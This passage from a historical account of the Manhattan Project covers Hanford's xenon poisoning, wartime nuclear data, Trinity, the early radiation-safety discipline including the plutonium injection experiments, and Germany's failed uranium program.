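The quick diagnosis depended on older research. Before the war, Chien-Shiung Wu, a doctoral student at Berkeley, had worked with Segrè on the radioactive xenon produced by uranium fission and identified two isotopes. According to *Scientific Spirit of Chien-Shiung Wu* (2025), their work had also produced the neutron absorption data that Hanford needed. That is hard to reconcile with Babcock's recollection that the strength of the absorption astonished everyone, including Fermi. But to match a decay curve, Wheeler mainly needed to know which isotopes existed and how fast they decayed, which prewar chemists could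 tell him.

Wheeler had also foreseen the general danger. A reactor of this type has few neutrons to spare. Babcock put the surplus at about 2 percent, which had to cover the neutrons absorbed by the cooling water, the aluminum tubes and the control rods. Wheeler calculated that a fission product could become a serious problem only if it absorbed neutrons about three times as strongly as any nucleus then known. Xenon-135 turned out to absorb them about 70 times as strongly.

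Wheeler and Babcock had looked for signs of such a product in the pilot pile at Oak Ridge, but its operators had never calibrated their instruments for this kind of measurement, so they learned nothing from the visit. Babcock could have insisted on a proper test, but he didn't want to make enemies of people he had to work with, and in 1986 he still didn't know whether he had been right. Leona Woods Marshall, another physicist at Hanford, recalled that the Oak Ridge reactor had behaved slightly oddly, though nobody could prove why. The effect would have been faint there in any case, because the loss from xenon grows with power. *Piles of piles* (2020), a comparison of wartime reactors, puts the B Reactor's design power at nearly a hundred times that of the Oak Ridge pile.

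The physicists had asked for about 1,500 fuel tubes, but DuPont had built 2,004. Filling the extra tubes with uranium gave the reactor enough additional neutrons to overcome the xenon.

Accounts differ on who deserves credit for the extra tubes. Nuclear Museum's *The Control Room* credits George Graves, Greenewalt's assistant, who insisted on a margin in case the physicists were wrong. Greenewalt then got Groves to agree to 500 more tubes. In Babcock's version, he and Graves persuaded DuPont's manufacturing managers on a Saturday afternoon, just before a supplier shipped the shielding blocks that needed extra holes. The change delayed work by about a week and made Babcock unpopular for several weeks. A letter in Physics Today, *notes on hanford reactor start up*, credits another DuPont engineer, Hood Worthington, with adding a third to the capacity, which was normal practice in chemical engineering.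 The accounts agree on the amount, since 504 tubes is about a third of 1,500.

Accounts also differ on whether the margin came from foresight or luck. A Hanford technical report, *Calculation of xenon in a Hanford pile*, states that the designers expected some fission product to absorb neutrons strongly and allowed for it without knowing which one. Babcock also remembered more ordinary reasons, such as tubes that came out slightly too thick and holes for instruments. Both are probably right. A general allowance for trouble covers unidentified problems, and here it also covered one that Wheeler had partly identified. According to Gosling, some scientists complained at the time that DuPont was too cautious.

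Babcock estimated that without the extra tubes, the reactor could still have run at lower power, which produces less xenon, and made perhaps two-fifths of the planned plutonium. This is more convincing than some veterans' claim that the reactor would never have worked without the tubes. The shortfall would still have been a serious setback for a project counting on plutonium for most of its bombs.

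Getting back on schedule took much longer than finding the cause. The reactor was running smoothly again by November and discharged its first irradiated uranium on Christmas Day, but it didn't reach full power until February 1945. The next two reactors, which started up in December and February, avoided the problem because all their tubes were filled beforehand.

### Measuring nuclei with almost nothing to measure

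When Los Alamos opened, physicists had only rough values for the fast-neutron cross sections. To predict a critical mass, they also needed better figures for how many neutrons each fission released and how those neutrons moved and scattered. Oppenheimer opened a conference there in April 1943 by listing the missing numbers. Many of the available values were uncertain by 25 to 50 percent or more, according to *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project and Comparison to Today's ENDF Data* (Chadwick, 2021).

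The prewar literature contained better data than some of its readers realized. In 1940 Frisch and Peierls guessed a fission cross section about eight times today's value, apparently because a French measurement of a different quantity misled them. Yet Merle Tuve's group in Washington had already measured fission in natural uranium at suitable energies, and the result appeared in Bohr and Wheeler's 1939 paper setting out their theory. Frisch and Peierls knew the paper but apparently missed the measurement.

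James Chadwick, who discovered the neutron, noticed Tuve's result and could still remember its page number thirty years later. Corrected for the small share of uranium-235, Tuve's figure was too low, at about a third of today's value. Chadwick suspected this because the figure was far below what the size of the nucleus suggested, and he and Frisch began measuring the quantity themselves at Liverpool.

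Los Alamos needed better measurements quickly and had very little to make them with. Its physicists took apart four university accelerators and rebuilt them in New Mexico, which gave them beams of neutrons with known energies. They then developed ways to count fissions in extremely small samples. The laboratory did not receive substantial quantities of enriched uranium or plutonium until late 1944 and 1945, so the designers relied on data from these small samples for most of their work. They could check the data only near the end, by bringing larger pieces close to criticality.

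By 1945 the physicists had cut many of the uncertainties to between 5 and 10 percent. Before then, estimates of the critical masses had swung widely, and the mood of the laboratory had swung with them, because a higher estimate meant a longer wait for Oak Ridge and Hanford to make enough material.

Many wartime measurements overstated how readily uranium-235 splits, judging by today's data. The physicists had underestimated some of their errors, as researchers often do when they don't know where an error comes from. As the project went on, the figures improved: estimates of the chance of fission fell, and estimates of the number of neutrons per fission rose. These two corrections have opposite effects on the calculated critical mass. For example, if the chance of fission is overestimated by a quarter and the number of neutrons is underestimated by a fifth, their product is still correct,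 because 1.25 × 0.8 = 1.

The estimates of critical mass from the start of the project were close to the final ones because the early errors canceled, which Chadwick calls a lucky coincidence. The measurements were still necessary, because nobody in 1943 could have known that the errors canceled. The program took about two years, and later physicists mainly improved its numbers.

### Trinity

The laboratory was confident enough in the uranium gun to use it in combat without a full-scale test, because the principle was simple and its physicists had tested every component. Few of them were as confident in implosion. Kenneth Bainbridge, who directed the Trinity test, explained that the step from separate experiments and theory to a working bomb was enormous. A failure over Japan would also have lost the advantage of surprise and might have given the enemy a large amount of plutonium.

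The laboratory took the possibility of failure seriously enough to build Jumbo, a 214-ton steel vessel meant to contain the plutonium if the bomb failed. If the explosives went off without a nuclear explosion, they would scatter plutonium that had taken months to make. From early 1944, a team looked for ways to catch it, and considered detonating the bomb in an underground bunker, a pile of sand, water or a steel container. In June Oppenheimer canceled a plan to cast a huge steel sphere because foundries doubted that they could make it. The team switched to a welded design that it had been developing at the same time, and this became Jumbo. Bainbridge thought the vessel represented the lowest point in the laboratory's hopes for implosion. By July 1945 the laboratory had grown more confident, and it didn't use Jumbo.

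The scientists were still far from sure that the bomb would work. On July 14 the physicist Edward Creutz set off a copy without plutonium, and the first results suggested that the implosion would be too weak. There was little time for more experiments, because President Truman was about to meet Stalin at Potsdam and the government wanted to know beforehand whether the bomb worked.

On July 16 the bomb worked better than many of the scientists had expected. The government later announced that the explosion was equivalent to 21,000 tons of TNT. A recent analysis of the debris, which Chadwick reports in the foreword, puts it at 24,800 tons, give or take 2,000.

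The test showed that the design worked, and therefore that the answers about shock waves, plutonium metal and nuclear data were good enough when used together. Lewis writes that it verified the calculations, but a single explosion couldn't show how accurate each answer was, particularly when the yield was higher than many had predicted, because errors can cancel in a bomb as they can in an estimate of critical mass. Comparing wartime measurements with modern ones gives better evidence of accuracy.

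Each time in the table runs from when the problem became clear to when the project could act on an answer. Several would be longer if they included the wait for samples or machines.

| Problem | Time to a usable answer | Prior knowledge used | What came after the war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor-made plutonium splits spontaneously too often for a gun | About 3 months to confirm; a year more to get around it with implosion | The 1940 warning about spontaneous fission; the 1942 idea of implosion | Nothing essential; the laboratory avoided the problem and did not remove it |
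| Nobody could calculate a converging shock wave | About 7 months from von Neumann's first visit to the first machine calculation | Shock equations from the nineteenth century; wartime blast research; punched-card methods from astronomy | Artificial viscosity as a working method, 1948 to 1950 |
| Measurements of plutonium's density disagreed | About 17 months, including a stable alloy | General metallurgy and X-ray methods; practice on uranium | The sixth phase; continuing research on the metal's behavior |
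| Xenon shut down the Hanford reactor | About a day to find the cause; more than 4 months to reach full power | Prewar studies of fission products; engineering practice of adding spare capacity | More precise predictions of how xenon builds up and decays |
| Nuclear data were too uncertain | About 2 years | Bohr and Wheeler's theory; prewar accelerators and measurements | Gradual improvement to today's values |

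## How was a radiation safety discipline created inside the bomb project?

The people who worked out how plutonium metal behaves also breathed some of it in. Nobody knew how much plutonium a human body could safely hold, and the reactors that made it gave off neutrons and gamma rays in quantities no hospital or laboratory had handled. The project gave these problems to a small group in Chicago in 1942, and by the end of the 1950s the group's work had become a profession called health physics. The group started from the prewar exposure limits for X-rays and radium, which doctors and physicists had set.

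### Two limits from before the war

X-rays burned many of the doctors and technicians who first used them, and some lost fingers. The first recommended limit, in 1902, was the smallest dose that fogged a photographic plate. In 1924 Arthur Mutscheller estimated that people working behind good shielding received about a tenth of a skin-reddening dose each month. He saw no injuries among them and proposed a limit of a tenth of that dose. In 1934 an American committee chose a similar figure, 0.1 roentgen a day. (The roentgen measures X-rays and gamma rays by the electric charge they produce in air.) Specialists called this a tolerance dose, meaning one that a person could receive indefinitely without harm. But they had inferred it from the absence of visible injuries in small groups of workers, a method that couldn't detect cancers that would appear thirty years later.

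The radium limit was based on evidence from people radium had injured. From 1917 a New Jersey company employed as many as 250 young women to paint watch dials with luminous radium paint. They shaped their brushes between their lips and swallowed a little paint each time. The body stores radium in bone, like calcium. There it gives off alpha particles, which can't get through skin but badly damage the cells next to them. By the mid-1920s some of the women had anemia and crumbling jaws, and bone cancers followed. When doctors exhumed Amelia Maggia, a dial painter who had died in 1922, they found 48.4 micrograms (millionths of a gram) of radium in her body.

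*The National Bureau of Standards and the Radium Dial Painters* (Coursey, 2022) describes how scientists used the dial painters' injuries to set a limit on radium in the body. The US Public Health Service examined hundreds of radium workers in 1929 and 1930, but its gamma-ray measurements had a probable error of 0.3 micrograms. The physicist Robley Evans spent much of the 1930s developing more sensitive ways to measure radium, using the gamma rays from a patient's body and the radon gas in the patient's breath. Harm seemed to require about a microgram or more. In May 1941, seven months before the United States entered the war, a committee that included Evans divided this by ten and set a limit of 0.1 micrograms. Its nine members also agreed that they would be comfortable if their wives and daughters carried that much radium, but left this test out of the published report.

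### Eight physicists in Chicago

In July 1942 the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, where Fermi would build the first pile, got a Health Division under Robert Stone, a radiologist who had treated cancer patients with a cyclotron at Berkeley. Stone's doctors could examine blood and skin, but they needed physicists to find out where the radiation was and how much reached people. Ernest Wollan led the physicists. The Health Physics Society (2024) counts eight founding members and credits them with coining the name "health physics", which the National Park Service's *Health Physics* describes as a disguise for the program's purpose. The eight included Herbert Parker, an English medical physicist who came from Seattle, and Karl Morgan, who had studied cosmic rays. Morgan recalled telling his recruiter there must be a mistake because he had never heard of health physics, and the recruiter replied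 that nobody in Chicago had either until a few weeks earlier.

The roentgen applied only to X-rays and gamma rays, but a pile also gives off neutrons, and uranium and plutonium give off alpha particles. Parker introduced a unit, the rep, that measures any radiation by the energy it leaves in a gram of tissue. However, the same energy does more damage when it comes from alpha particles or fast neutrons, because they leave it in short, dense tracks, causing damage that is harder for a cell to repair. Parker's second unit, the rem, therefore multiplies the dose in rep by a factor that depends on the kind of radiation.

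Suppose that fast neutrons do ten times as much harm as gamma rays for the same energy. A worker who receives 0.05 rep of gamma rays and 0.02 rep of neutrons in a day has absorbed 0.07 rep, which looks acceptable. The total in rem is 0.05 + 0.2 = 0.25, two and a half times the tolerance dose. The factor of ten has to come from biological experiments, so the unit was available before reliable values for such factors were.

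Instruments took up much of the group's time. According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *75 years of science and technology*, dose limits were almost ten years old by then, but Chicago needed a new section to build devices for monitoring workers. Wollan developed a badge with film that darkened as its wearer received radiation, improving on the dental film that the Public Health Service had placed on radium workers in the early 1920s. ORAU's *Ernest Wollan's Film Badge from Manhattan Project (ca.1943)* calls him the first person to use the title "health physicist". According to Nuclear Museum's *Radiation and Safety Monitoring*, the physicist James Schoke built some of Chicago's detectors to catch people stealing uranium, and only later for safety. Some wartime detectors weighed 20 pounds.

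### A limit for plutonium

Plutonium didn't seem an urgent hazard while chemists had only micrograms of it. In January 1944 the pilot pile at Oak Ridge began to supply milligrams, with grams to follow. Glenn Seaborg, who ran the plutonium chemistry in Chicago, wrote to Stone twice that month, saying he was "seriously worried" about his staff. Plutonium was a heavy metal like radium and would probably settle in bone, where it would give off alpha particles for the rest of a person's life.

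Moss and Eckhardt, in *The Human Plutonium Injection Experiments*, an article in Los Alamos's own magazine, reconstruct how Stone had a limit by January 19:

- A microgram of radium undergoes about 16 times as many decays per second as a microgram of plutonium.
- Radium's decay products also give off alpha particles, which roughly triples the energy that each decay of radium delivers.
- A microgram of plutonium should therefore do about a fiftieth as much damage as a microgram of radium.
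- Fifty times the radium limit of 0.1 micrograms is 5 micrograms.

At the meeting that adopted this limit, Arthur Compton said the factor of 50 was probably the worst case. It held only if plutonium went to the same parts of the body as radium. Joseph Hamilton at Berkeley could check this in rats, but he had apparently turned down earlier offers of a few micrograms of plutonium because he expected more reliable results from milligrams. Compton now sent him 11 milligrams, about 2 percent of what the pilot pile had produced so far.

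Within weeks Hamilton found that rats absorb less than 0.05 percent of the plutonium they swallow. The serious dangers were therefore dust in the lungs and contaminated wounds. Other results were more worrying. Only about half of the absorbed plutonium went to bone, compared with 99 percent of radium, and much of the rest went to the liver. Inside bone, radium spreads through the mineral, but plutonium stays on the surfaces, close to the marrow that makes blood cells. At doses that killed animals within 30 days, Chicago researchers found the two metals equally poisonous. At lower doses plutonium was less poisonous, typically by a factor of about 4.

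A conference in May 1945 failed to agree on a number for the plutonium limit. Afterward Wright Langham, a biochemist at Los Alamos, urged a "conservative arbitrary limit" of 1 microgram because the laboratory needed something to work with, though he thought the figure was probably stricter than necessary. In late June the Manhattan District's medical office cut the limit to 1 microgram, while Hanford, which handled plutonium by remote control, adopted 0.5. Neither figure came from a formula, since multiplying the radium limit by four would have given 0.4 micrograms.

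American, British and Canadian experts recommended the same plutonium limit as Hanford's in 1949, and the international limits of the mid-1990s still implied about the same amount. This agreement was due partly to caution and partly to luck, because in 1945 nobody had data on cancers caused by plutonium in people.

### Finding the plutonium in a worker

Doctors could detect radium from outside the body or in the breath, but neither method worked for plutonium. Chicago's doctors had expected changes in blood counts to give the earliest warning of overexposure, but for plutonium these changes came too late.

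The remaining option was to test workers' urine. Animals eventually excreted about 0.01 percent of their plutonium in urine each day. At that rate, a worker carrying 1 microgram would excrete a tenth of a nanogram a day. About 14 atoms in a day's urine would decay each minute, and a detector that caught half of these decays would register about 7 counts a minute.

In August 1944, just as Los Alamos was reorganizing around implosion, Oppenheimer authorized research on a urine test for plutonium, provided that it used fewer than ten people. By February 1945 chemists had a working method. They dried a full day's urine, destroyed the organic matter with acid and extracted the plutonium. Contamination was a serious problem, because a speck of dust from a worker's hand could contain more plutonium than the urine did. Samples that workers collected at home averaged 20 counts a minute. The average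 fell to 2.2 when workers stayed away from work for two days, showered in a hospital and wore white gloves to urinate.

The laboratory also swabbed workers' noses for plutonium dust. In a trial of the urine test on 36 people, the 14 who had ever had a high nose count averaged 1.2 counts a minute, and the other 22 averaged 0.2. This is good evidence that the urine test was detecting real exposures. But to convert counts into an amount in the body, the doctors had to assume people excreted plutonium at the same rate as animals, and the rate varied as much as fivefold among rodents. If people excreted it at twice the animal rate, every estimate would be double the true amount.

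### Eighteen patients

In March 1945 Louis Hempelmann, the doctor who led the Los Alamos Health Group, and several colleagues asked the Army to arrange a plutonium injection for a hospital patient so they could measure how fast humans excrete it. On April 10 an Army doctor at Oak Ridge injected 4.7 micrograms into Ebb Cade, a construction worker in his fifties who had broken several bones in a car accident. By July 1947 doctors at Oak Ridge, Rochester, Chicago and San Francisco had injected 18 people, the youngest a boy of four. Most received about 5 micrograms, but two terminally ill patients in Chicago received 95 each.

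A federal panel, the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE), reviewed the injections half a century later. ACHRE's *Chapter 5* concludes that none of the patients could have expected a medical benefit and that they probably didn't consent to such an experiment. All the available evidence suggests that none of the Rochester patients knew about the experiment. A doctor who claimed to have injected Cade said nobody had obtained Cade's consent. Patients in Chicago heard that the substance was "not necessarily" for their benefit, which the committee calls misleading.

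The researchers tried to limit the risk of cancer by choosing people who were unlikely to live another ten years, but they were sometimes wrong. Doctors in San Francisco believed that Albert Stevens, a house painter, was dying of stomach cancer. He actually had an ulcer and lived for almost 21 more years. His injection included a much more radioactive isotope, plutonium-238, and Moss and Eckhardt put his total dose at 6,400 rem, the highest of the 18.

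Hecker (1995), then director of Los Alamos, defended the 5-microgram dose as the smallest that available methods could measure. He also argued that animal experiments had ruled out immediate harm and that the researchers had expected the risk of cancer to be quite small. He has a point about immediate harm, but Rochester's doctors began giving 5 micrograms months after the project had cut its workers' limit to 1 microgram. Two of the researchers estimated in a draft report from 1947 or 1948 that parts of the body could receive ten times the accepted safe dose. ACHRE couldn't determine whether the plutonium had physically harmed anyone, but it judged the experiments unethical.

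Wartime urgency explains little of this, since asking for volunteers would hardly have delayed the bomb. Only three of the 18 injections took place before Japan surrendered, and the project based the stricter limit it adopted in June 1945 on animal experiments. Results from the first three patients did show that people excrete plutonium at roughly the same rate as animals, which supported the urine test, and ACHRE accepts that the results still help to protect nuclear workers. But the committee saw no reason why the researchers couldn't have asked for volunteers. Doctors at the same Rochester hospital had asked for them in 1944 for a similar study of polonium, another alpha emitter, and had found five.

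The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that took over in January 1947, kept the injections secret. According to ACHRE's *The AEC's Reaction*, its reasons were not directly related to national security, and the committee thought it mainly feared lawsuits and bad publicity. When the AEC had survivors examined in 1973, it hid the purpose from two of them. AIP's *Panel Releases Report on Human Radiation Experiments* (1995) quotes the committee's view that, across all the experiments it reviewed, secrecy and later dishonesty probably did more damage than the radiation.

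### Advice and authority

The Health Group at Los Alamos could measure, warn and recommend. In May 1944 the chemist Ted Magel lifted the lid of a crucible without wearing a respirator, and his nose swab gave 11,372 counts a minute, where 100 was enough to indicate an exposure. The safety committee told him to follow the rules in future, and he kept working with plutonium until he left that August. By the end of that month, the laboratory had received 51 grams of plutonium and lost 15 of them in experiments. Joseph Kennedy, who ran the chemistry division, warned his staff that several grams might be scattered around their building.

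The next June, three weeks before the Trinity test, Hempelmann wrote to Kennedy that exposures among the people recovering plutonium from waste seemed to be "getting completely out of hand". He told Oppenheimer that he would advise Kennedy to move men to other work once they reached the limit. The laboratory printed a rule to this effect in a safety handbook dated August 17, two days after Japan announced its surrender. Hempelmann's group also asked that visitors to the Trinity crater apply through the group, but this was again only a recommendation, and Carr concludes that the group "possessed no real authority".

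Hempelmann's superiors had other priorities. In 1943 the Army made Stafford Warren, a radiologist, medical director of the whole project, and his relations with Stone's division in Chicago soon became strained. The Nuclear Museum, drawing on the historian Barton Hacker's book *The Dragon's Tail*, describes Warren as committed to military expediency and close to Groves.

Safety staff had more influence at Hanford. Before a hazardous job began, a health physicist wrote a special work permit that the workers had to review (National Park Service, *B Reactor Health Physics Exhibit an Order for Safety*). Remote handling also kept people away from the plutonium. Safety staff at Los Alamos had less chance to plan like this, because the chemists were still inventing their procedures and often worked by hand. Oppenheimer told Warren in March 1945 that the hazards at Los Alamos were probably "very much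 more serious" than those at any other site.

The project's radiation safety was worse outside its sites. The Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Health Physics & Nuclear Medicine During the Manhattan Project* reports that large amounts of radioactive material entered the Columbia River at Hanford and the Clinch River in Tennessee, and that many of the records surfaced only recently.

### Accidents and fallout

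Los Alamos had 24 fatal accidents between 1943 and 1946, most of them in construction, according to the Nuclear Museum. Radiation caused two of these deaths, both after the fighting had stopped. Physicists there measured how close a piece of plutonium was to a chain reaction by surrounding it by hand with materials that reflect neutrons back into it. On August 21, 1945, Harry Daghlian dropped a reflecting brick onto such an assembly and started a brief chain reaction. He died 25 days later. On May 21, 1946, Louis Slotin was using a screwdriver to hold a reflector in place when the screwdriver slipped. He died nine days later, and seven other people in the room received smaller doses. Later estimates put Daghlian's dose at about 500 rem and Slotin's at about 2,100.

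Health physicists could do little once an accident like this had started, because the burst was over before anyone could react. The physicists already knew the work was dangerous and had nicknamed it "tickling the dragon's tail". After Slotin's death, the laboratory stopped doing the experiments by hand and moved the operators to a control room about a quarter of a mile away. The change required engineering but no new science, so the laboratory could have made it before either man died.

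The safety plan for the Trinity test advised participants to accept no more than 5 roentgens in one exposure, which equaled 50 days at the prewar tolerance dose. The upper limit for two weeks was 75 roentgens, equal to about two years at that dose. The physicist Herbert Anderson and his colleagues measured radiation near the crater. Anderson worked from a lead-lined tank that was supposed to let in only a fiftieth of the radiation. Their readings went into a map that helped others stay under the 5-roentgen limit.

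People living downwind had no such protection. Monitors followed the fallout across New Mexico, but the Army had told residents nothing beforehand and evacuated nobody. The National Cancer Institute published its reconstruction of their doses 75 years later, in a special issue of *Health Physics*, and estimated that the fallout had probably caused several hundred cancers, many of them in the thyroid. Doctors can't tell which cases the fallout caused, because far more people in the state would have developed cancer anyway.

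### From a project group to a profession

After the war, members of the Chicago group led the new field. Morgan ran health physics at Oak Ridge for almost three decades, and Parker ran it at Hanford. Both also headed subcommittees of the national body that set radiation limits. The National Bureau of Standards' *Maximum Permissible Amounts of Radioisotopes in the Human Body* made some of their work official in the early 1950s. The Health Physics Society formed in the mid-1950s with Morgan as its first president, and its journal began in 1958.

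Radiation safety went quickly from its first group to a specialist journal, in sixteen years, and much of its working method dates from the first three years. By August 1945 the project had film badges, urine tests, work permits, a unit for comparing kinds of radiation and a usable limit for plutonium. Physicists and chemists could develop most of these in parallel, and they could usually tell within days or months whether an instrument or a test worked.

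### Waiting for the cancers

It took much longer to find out whether a limit prevented cancer, because cancers from radium typically appeared 10 to 30 years after exposure. A larger study can detect a smaller risk, but it can't shorten that delay. Morgan later said that his group had never established that any dose was safe, only which doses it considered acceptable.

Animal experiments produced some results earlier, but even these took years. In 1952 researchers began injecting dogs with plutonium. At one fairly low dose, a third of the dogs developed bone cancer, and those with cancer lived an average of 9.9 years after the injection.

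The best evidence in people comes from the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Researchers have followed more than 90,000 of them since 1950. Leukemia appeared first, 2 to 25 years after exposure, while most solid tumors took 25 to 40 years to appear. By 1977 the International Commission on Radiological Protection was using a risk of about one fatal cancer for every 10,000 rem of combined dose to everyone exposed. In 1990 it raised that figure fourfold, based on more deaths and revised estimates of the survivors' doses.

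These results make the wartime limit look much less safe than it did at the time. A worker who received the full 0.1 roentgen on 300 days a year for three years would have accumulated about 90 rem. On the 1990 figures, that dose carries a 3.6 percent chance of death from a cancer caused by the radiation. The limit for workers fell from about 30 rem a year in 1934 to 15 in 1949, 5 in the late 1950s and an average of 2 in 1990. Better evidence accounted for only some of these changes. Fear of genetic effects also helped push the limits down. Researchers in the early 1950s thought they saw such effects among the survivors' children, but the finding turned out to be wrong.

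Hempelmann and his successors also followed about two dozen Los Alamos workers who had taken in plutonium during the war. Nearly all carried between 0.1 and 1.2 micrograms, by the estimates of the time. By the end of 1994, seven of 26 had died, fewer than half the number expected for American men of their age. One died of bone cancer, which is rare, but the group is too small to show whether plutonium caused it.

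The radium limit that the project had borrowed also took decades to check. Later studies found no bone cancers among 644 dial painters who had taken in less than 100 micrograms of radium, but 15 among the 22 who had taken in between 1,000 and 2,500. Since the body soon gets rid of most of the radium it takes in, these results broadly support the committee's choice of 0.1 micrograms retained. However, one follow-up found a cancer in someone who retained only 0.45 micrograms, less than half the amount that had seemed harmless in 1941. Loutit's *Malignancy from Radium* (1970) still described the human evidence behind the limits for radioactive substances inside the body as "rather inadequate". Researchers are still using old records to work out how much radiation the dial painters received (Martinez, Jokisch and colleagues, 2025, *Archival records housed at USTUR support radium dial worker dosimetry*).

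## Why did the German uranium project fail to move as fast?

Many of the Manhattan Project's scientists believed, with reason, that they were racing Germany. Hahn and Strassmann had discovered fission in Berlin, the physicists who stayed in Germany had read the same papers as those who left, and the German army opened an office for nuclear research in June 1939, four months before Roosevelt set up the Uranium Committee. Yet Germany surrendered in May 1945 with no bomb, no plutonium and no reactor that could sustain a chain reaction. The two countries started from nearly the same published physics, so Germany is the closest available test of what else a crash program needs.

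### From 1939 to Haigerloch

In April 1939 Paul Harteck, a physical chemist in Hamburg, wrote to the Army Ordnance Office, which developed the army's weapons, that fission might produce a powerful explosive. *The Peculiarities of the German Uranium Project (1939–1945)* (Popp and de Klerk, 2023) quotes his later explanation that "there was no support for scientific research in those days". The army put the physicist Kurt Diebner in charge of a small nuclear section. Around the outbreak of war, the army took over and enlarged a civilian research group, whose members became known as the Uranium Club. It asked the most famous member, the Nobel laureate Werner Heisenberg, to work out how to use the energy in uranium.

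Heisenberg reported in December that a reactor could run on natural uranium with either heavy water or very pure carbon as the moderator. An explosive would need almost pure uranium-235, and he expected that separating it would take an enormous technical effort. So the club concentrated on a reactor. The army planned to wait for a self-sustaining chain reaction before it began developing practical machines or explosives. Groves, by contrast, told DuPont to start on the plutonium plant a day before Fermi's pile achieved a chain reaction.

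In April 1940 Germany invaded Norway, which had the world's only large heavy-water plant. The following January Walther Bothe in Heidelberg measured discouragingly high neutron absorption in German graphite. The club relied on heavy water from then on, although the date of the choice is uncertain. *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) dates it to May 1940 but also attributes it to Bothe's measurement, which came eight months later. Popp and de Klerk had earlier found no document recording the choice.

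In December 1941, with the war in Russia going badly, the army decided to concentrate on research that would produce weapons within about nine months. Early in 1942 it began handing the uranium work to the civilian Reich Research Council. That spring Heisenberg and Robert Döpel in Leipzig built a small pile that gave out slightly more neutrons than its source put in. Fermi's group reached the same point a month or two later. In June the scientists told Albert Speer, the armaments minister, that a bomb was possible in principle but would not be ready during the war. Speer approved modest funding for a reactor. A fire destroyed the Leipzig pile the same month.

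The Allies attacked the Norwegian plant anyway. A glider assault in November 1942 failed and killed 41 people, according to MiGFlug's *Hitler’s Bomb Died on a Frozen Plateau*. On the night of February 27, 1943, saboteurs destroyed more than 500 kilograms of heavy water. The plant had started at about 10 kilograms a month, and even at the 180 kilograms that Harteck's improvements eventually made possible, the loss equaled nearly three months of production. In August 1945, a New York newspaper used the story to suggest that Germany had come close to a bomb. Wellerstein's *bad history meets bad journalism* (2015) calls this an exaggeration. The raids hurt the reactor experiments, but they can't explain why Germany decided against a large program, because the first raid came five months after the meeting with Speer, when that decision had already been made.

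Heisenberg's group built its last pile in the spring of 1945 in Haigerloch, a small town in southwestern Germany, after most of the institute had left Berlin. The pile contained about 1.4 tons of heavy water. Heisenberg put its multiplication factor, *k*, at 0.85, short of the 1 needed for a self-sustaining reaction. An Italian study in 2009 got 0.86, though *New Neutronics Analysis of Heisenberg’s B-VIII Reactor* (2022) disputes that study. At 0.85, each neutron from the source leads to about 6.7 neutrons in all (1 + 0.85 + 0.85² and so on) before the reaction dies out. An American team reached the laboratory on April 23.

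Popp and de Klerk count fewer than a hundred people in the project, spread over 22 institutes in 12 cities. They put its total cost at about 10 million marks, which they convert to $2 million; at the exchange rate in the 2026 article, it would be $4 million. By comparison, the electricity for one of the plants at Oak Ridge cost nearly $8 million. The table compares Germany's total wartime production of heavy water and uranium, as given by Park, Glaser and colleagues (2024), with American figures.

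| | Germany | United States |
|---|---|---|
| People | Fewer than 100 | About 125,000 at the peak |
| Cost | $2 million to $4 million | About $2 billion |
| Heavy water | 2 tons | About 20 tons, and 10 more in Canada |
| Uranium for reactors | 14 tons | About 100 tons in the Oak Ridge pilot pile alone |
| Cyclotrons running in 1939 | None, apart from a very small accelerator in Bonn | 9 |
| First pile to multiply neutrons | Spring 1942 | Summer 1942 |
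| First self-sustaining chain reaction | None | December 1942 |

### Was the graphite measurement a mistake?

After the war Heisenberg blamed Bothe for the lack of a reactor. In a 1967 interview he said that air between the graphite blocks had spoiled Bothe's measurement. In many later accounts, Germany lost the race because of this one bad experiment. Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) reworked the data in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* and came to a different conclusion.

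Bothe placed a neutron source in a sphere of graphite and measured how far the neutrons spread. Strong absorption shortens that distance, but so does frequent scattering, so Bothe needed a figure for scattering to calculate the absorption:

σₐ = 1 / (3*N*²σₛ*L*²)

Here σₐ and σₛ are the cross sections for absorption and scattering, *N* is the number of atoms in a cubic centimeter, and *L* is the distance, which came out at about 36 centimeters. Cross sections are usually given in barns, a tiny unit of area. Bothe used 4 barns for scattering, below the modern value of 4.93, so the calculated absorption was about a fifth too high, at 9.2 thousandths of a barn instead of 7.7. Fermi's group used almost the same wrong value for scattering, so this error can't explain why the two countries chose differently.

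Bothe also had to find out how much of the absorption came from the carbon and how much from impurities. He burned some graphite, measured the ash, and concluded that carbon itself absorbed 7.5 thousandths of a barn. The true figure is 3.2. Most of the difference came from boron, which absorbs more than 200,000 times as many neutrons per atom as carbon. Bothe reasonably assumed that any boron would stay in the ash, but some of it escapes as a gas, which chemists didn't fully understand until the 1950s. Later in 1941 Wilhelm Hanle at Göttingen found about seven boron atoms per million in the same graphite. Bothe apparently never heard of the result directly, probably partly because the army had told the groups in early 1940 to keep their findings secret even from one another.

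So Bothe's result was right for German graphite but not for carbon in general. Heisenberg's explanation that air gaps caused the error doesn't fit the data, because even 1 percent of air would have more than doubled the absorption. Fermi's results at Columbia that same January were equally discouraging, according to *Revisiting the failure of Germany’s wartime nuclear program* (2025), a summary of the study by EPJ H, the journal that published it. The Americans then found a source of petroleum coke in Pennsylvania with very little boron. Coke is the solid left after heating oil or coal, and manufacturers make graphite from it. Germany's imports of American petroleum coke had stopped in January 1940, and its manufacturers increasingly had to use coal.

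Some evidence points the other way. In 1947 a manager at Siemens, which made the German graphite, claimed that the company could have supplied a small amount of purer graphite in 1940. Lothar Koester, a reactor specialist, argued in 1980 that the physicists could have built a pile with the existing graphite if they had used more of it. A larger pile loses fewer neutrons through its surface, but it doesn't reduce what the boron absorbs, so Koester's argument works only if fission produced more neutrons than the pile absorbed. Popp and de Klerk relied on both claims in 2023 when they called the choice of heavy water unjustified. In their 2026 article with Reed, they call Park and colleagues' analysis correct.

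Heavy water also worked as a moderator, and the Americans ran a reactor with 6.3 tons of it in May 1944. Choosing heavy water slowed Germany mainly because one foreign plant supplied it and nobody paid for enough new capacity.

### The calculation Heisenberg didn't finish

In 1940 Frisch and Peierls estimated the critical mass of uranium-235 in only a few days. Meyer and Schwarz looked for a German equivalent in Heisenberg's reports from the same winter (*The Theory of Nuclear Explosives That Heisenberg Did not Present to the German Military*). The reports contained most of the necessary theory, but Heisenberg gave no number for the critical mass.

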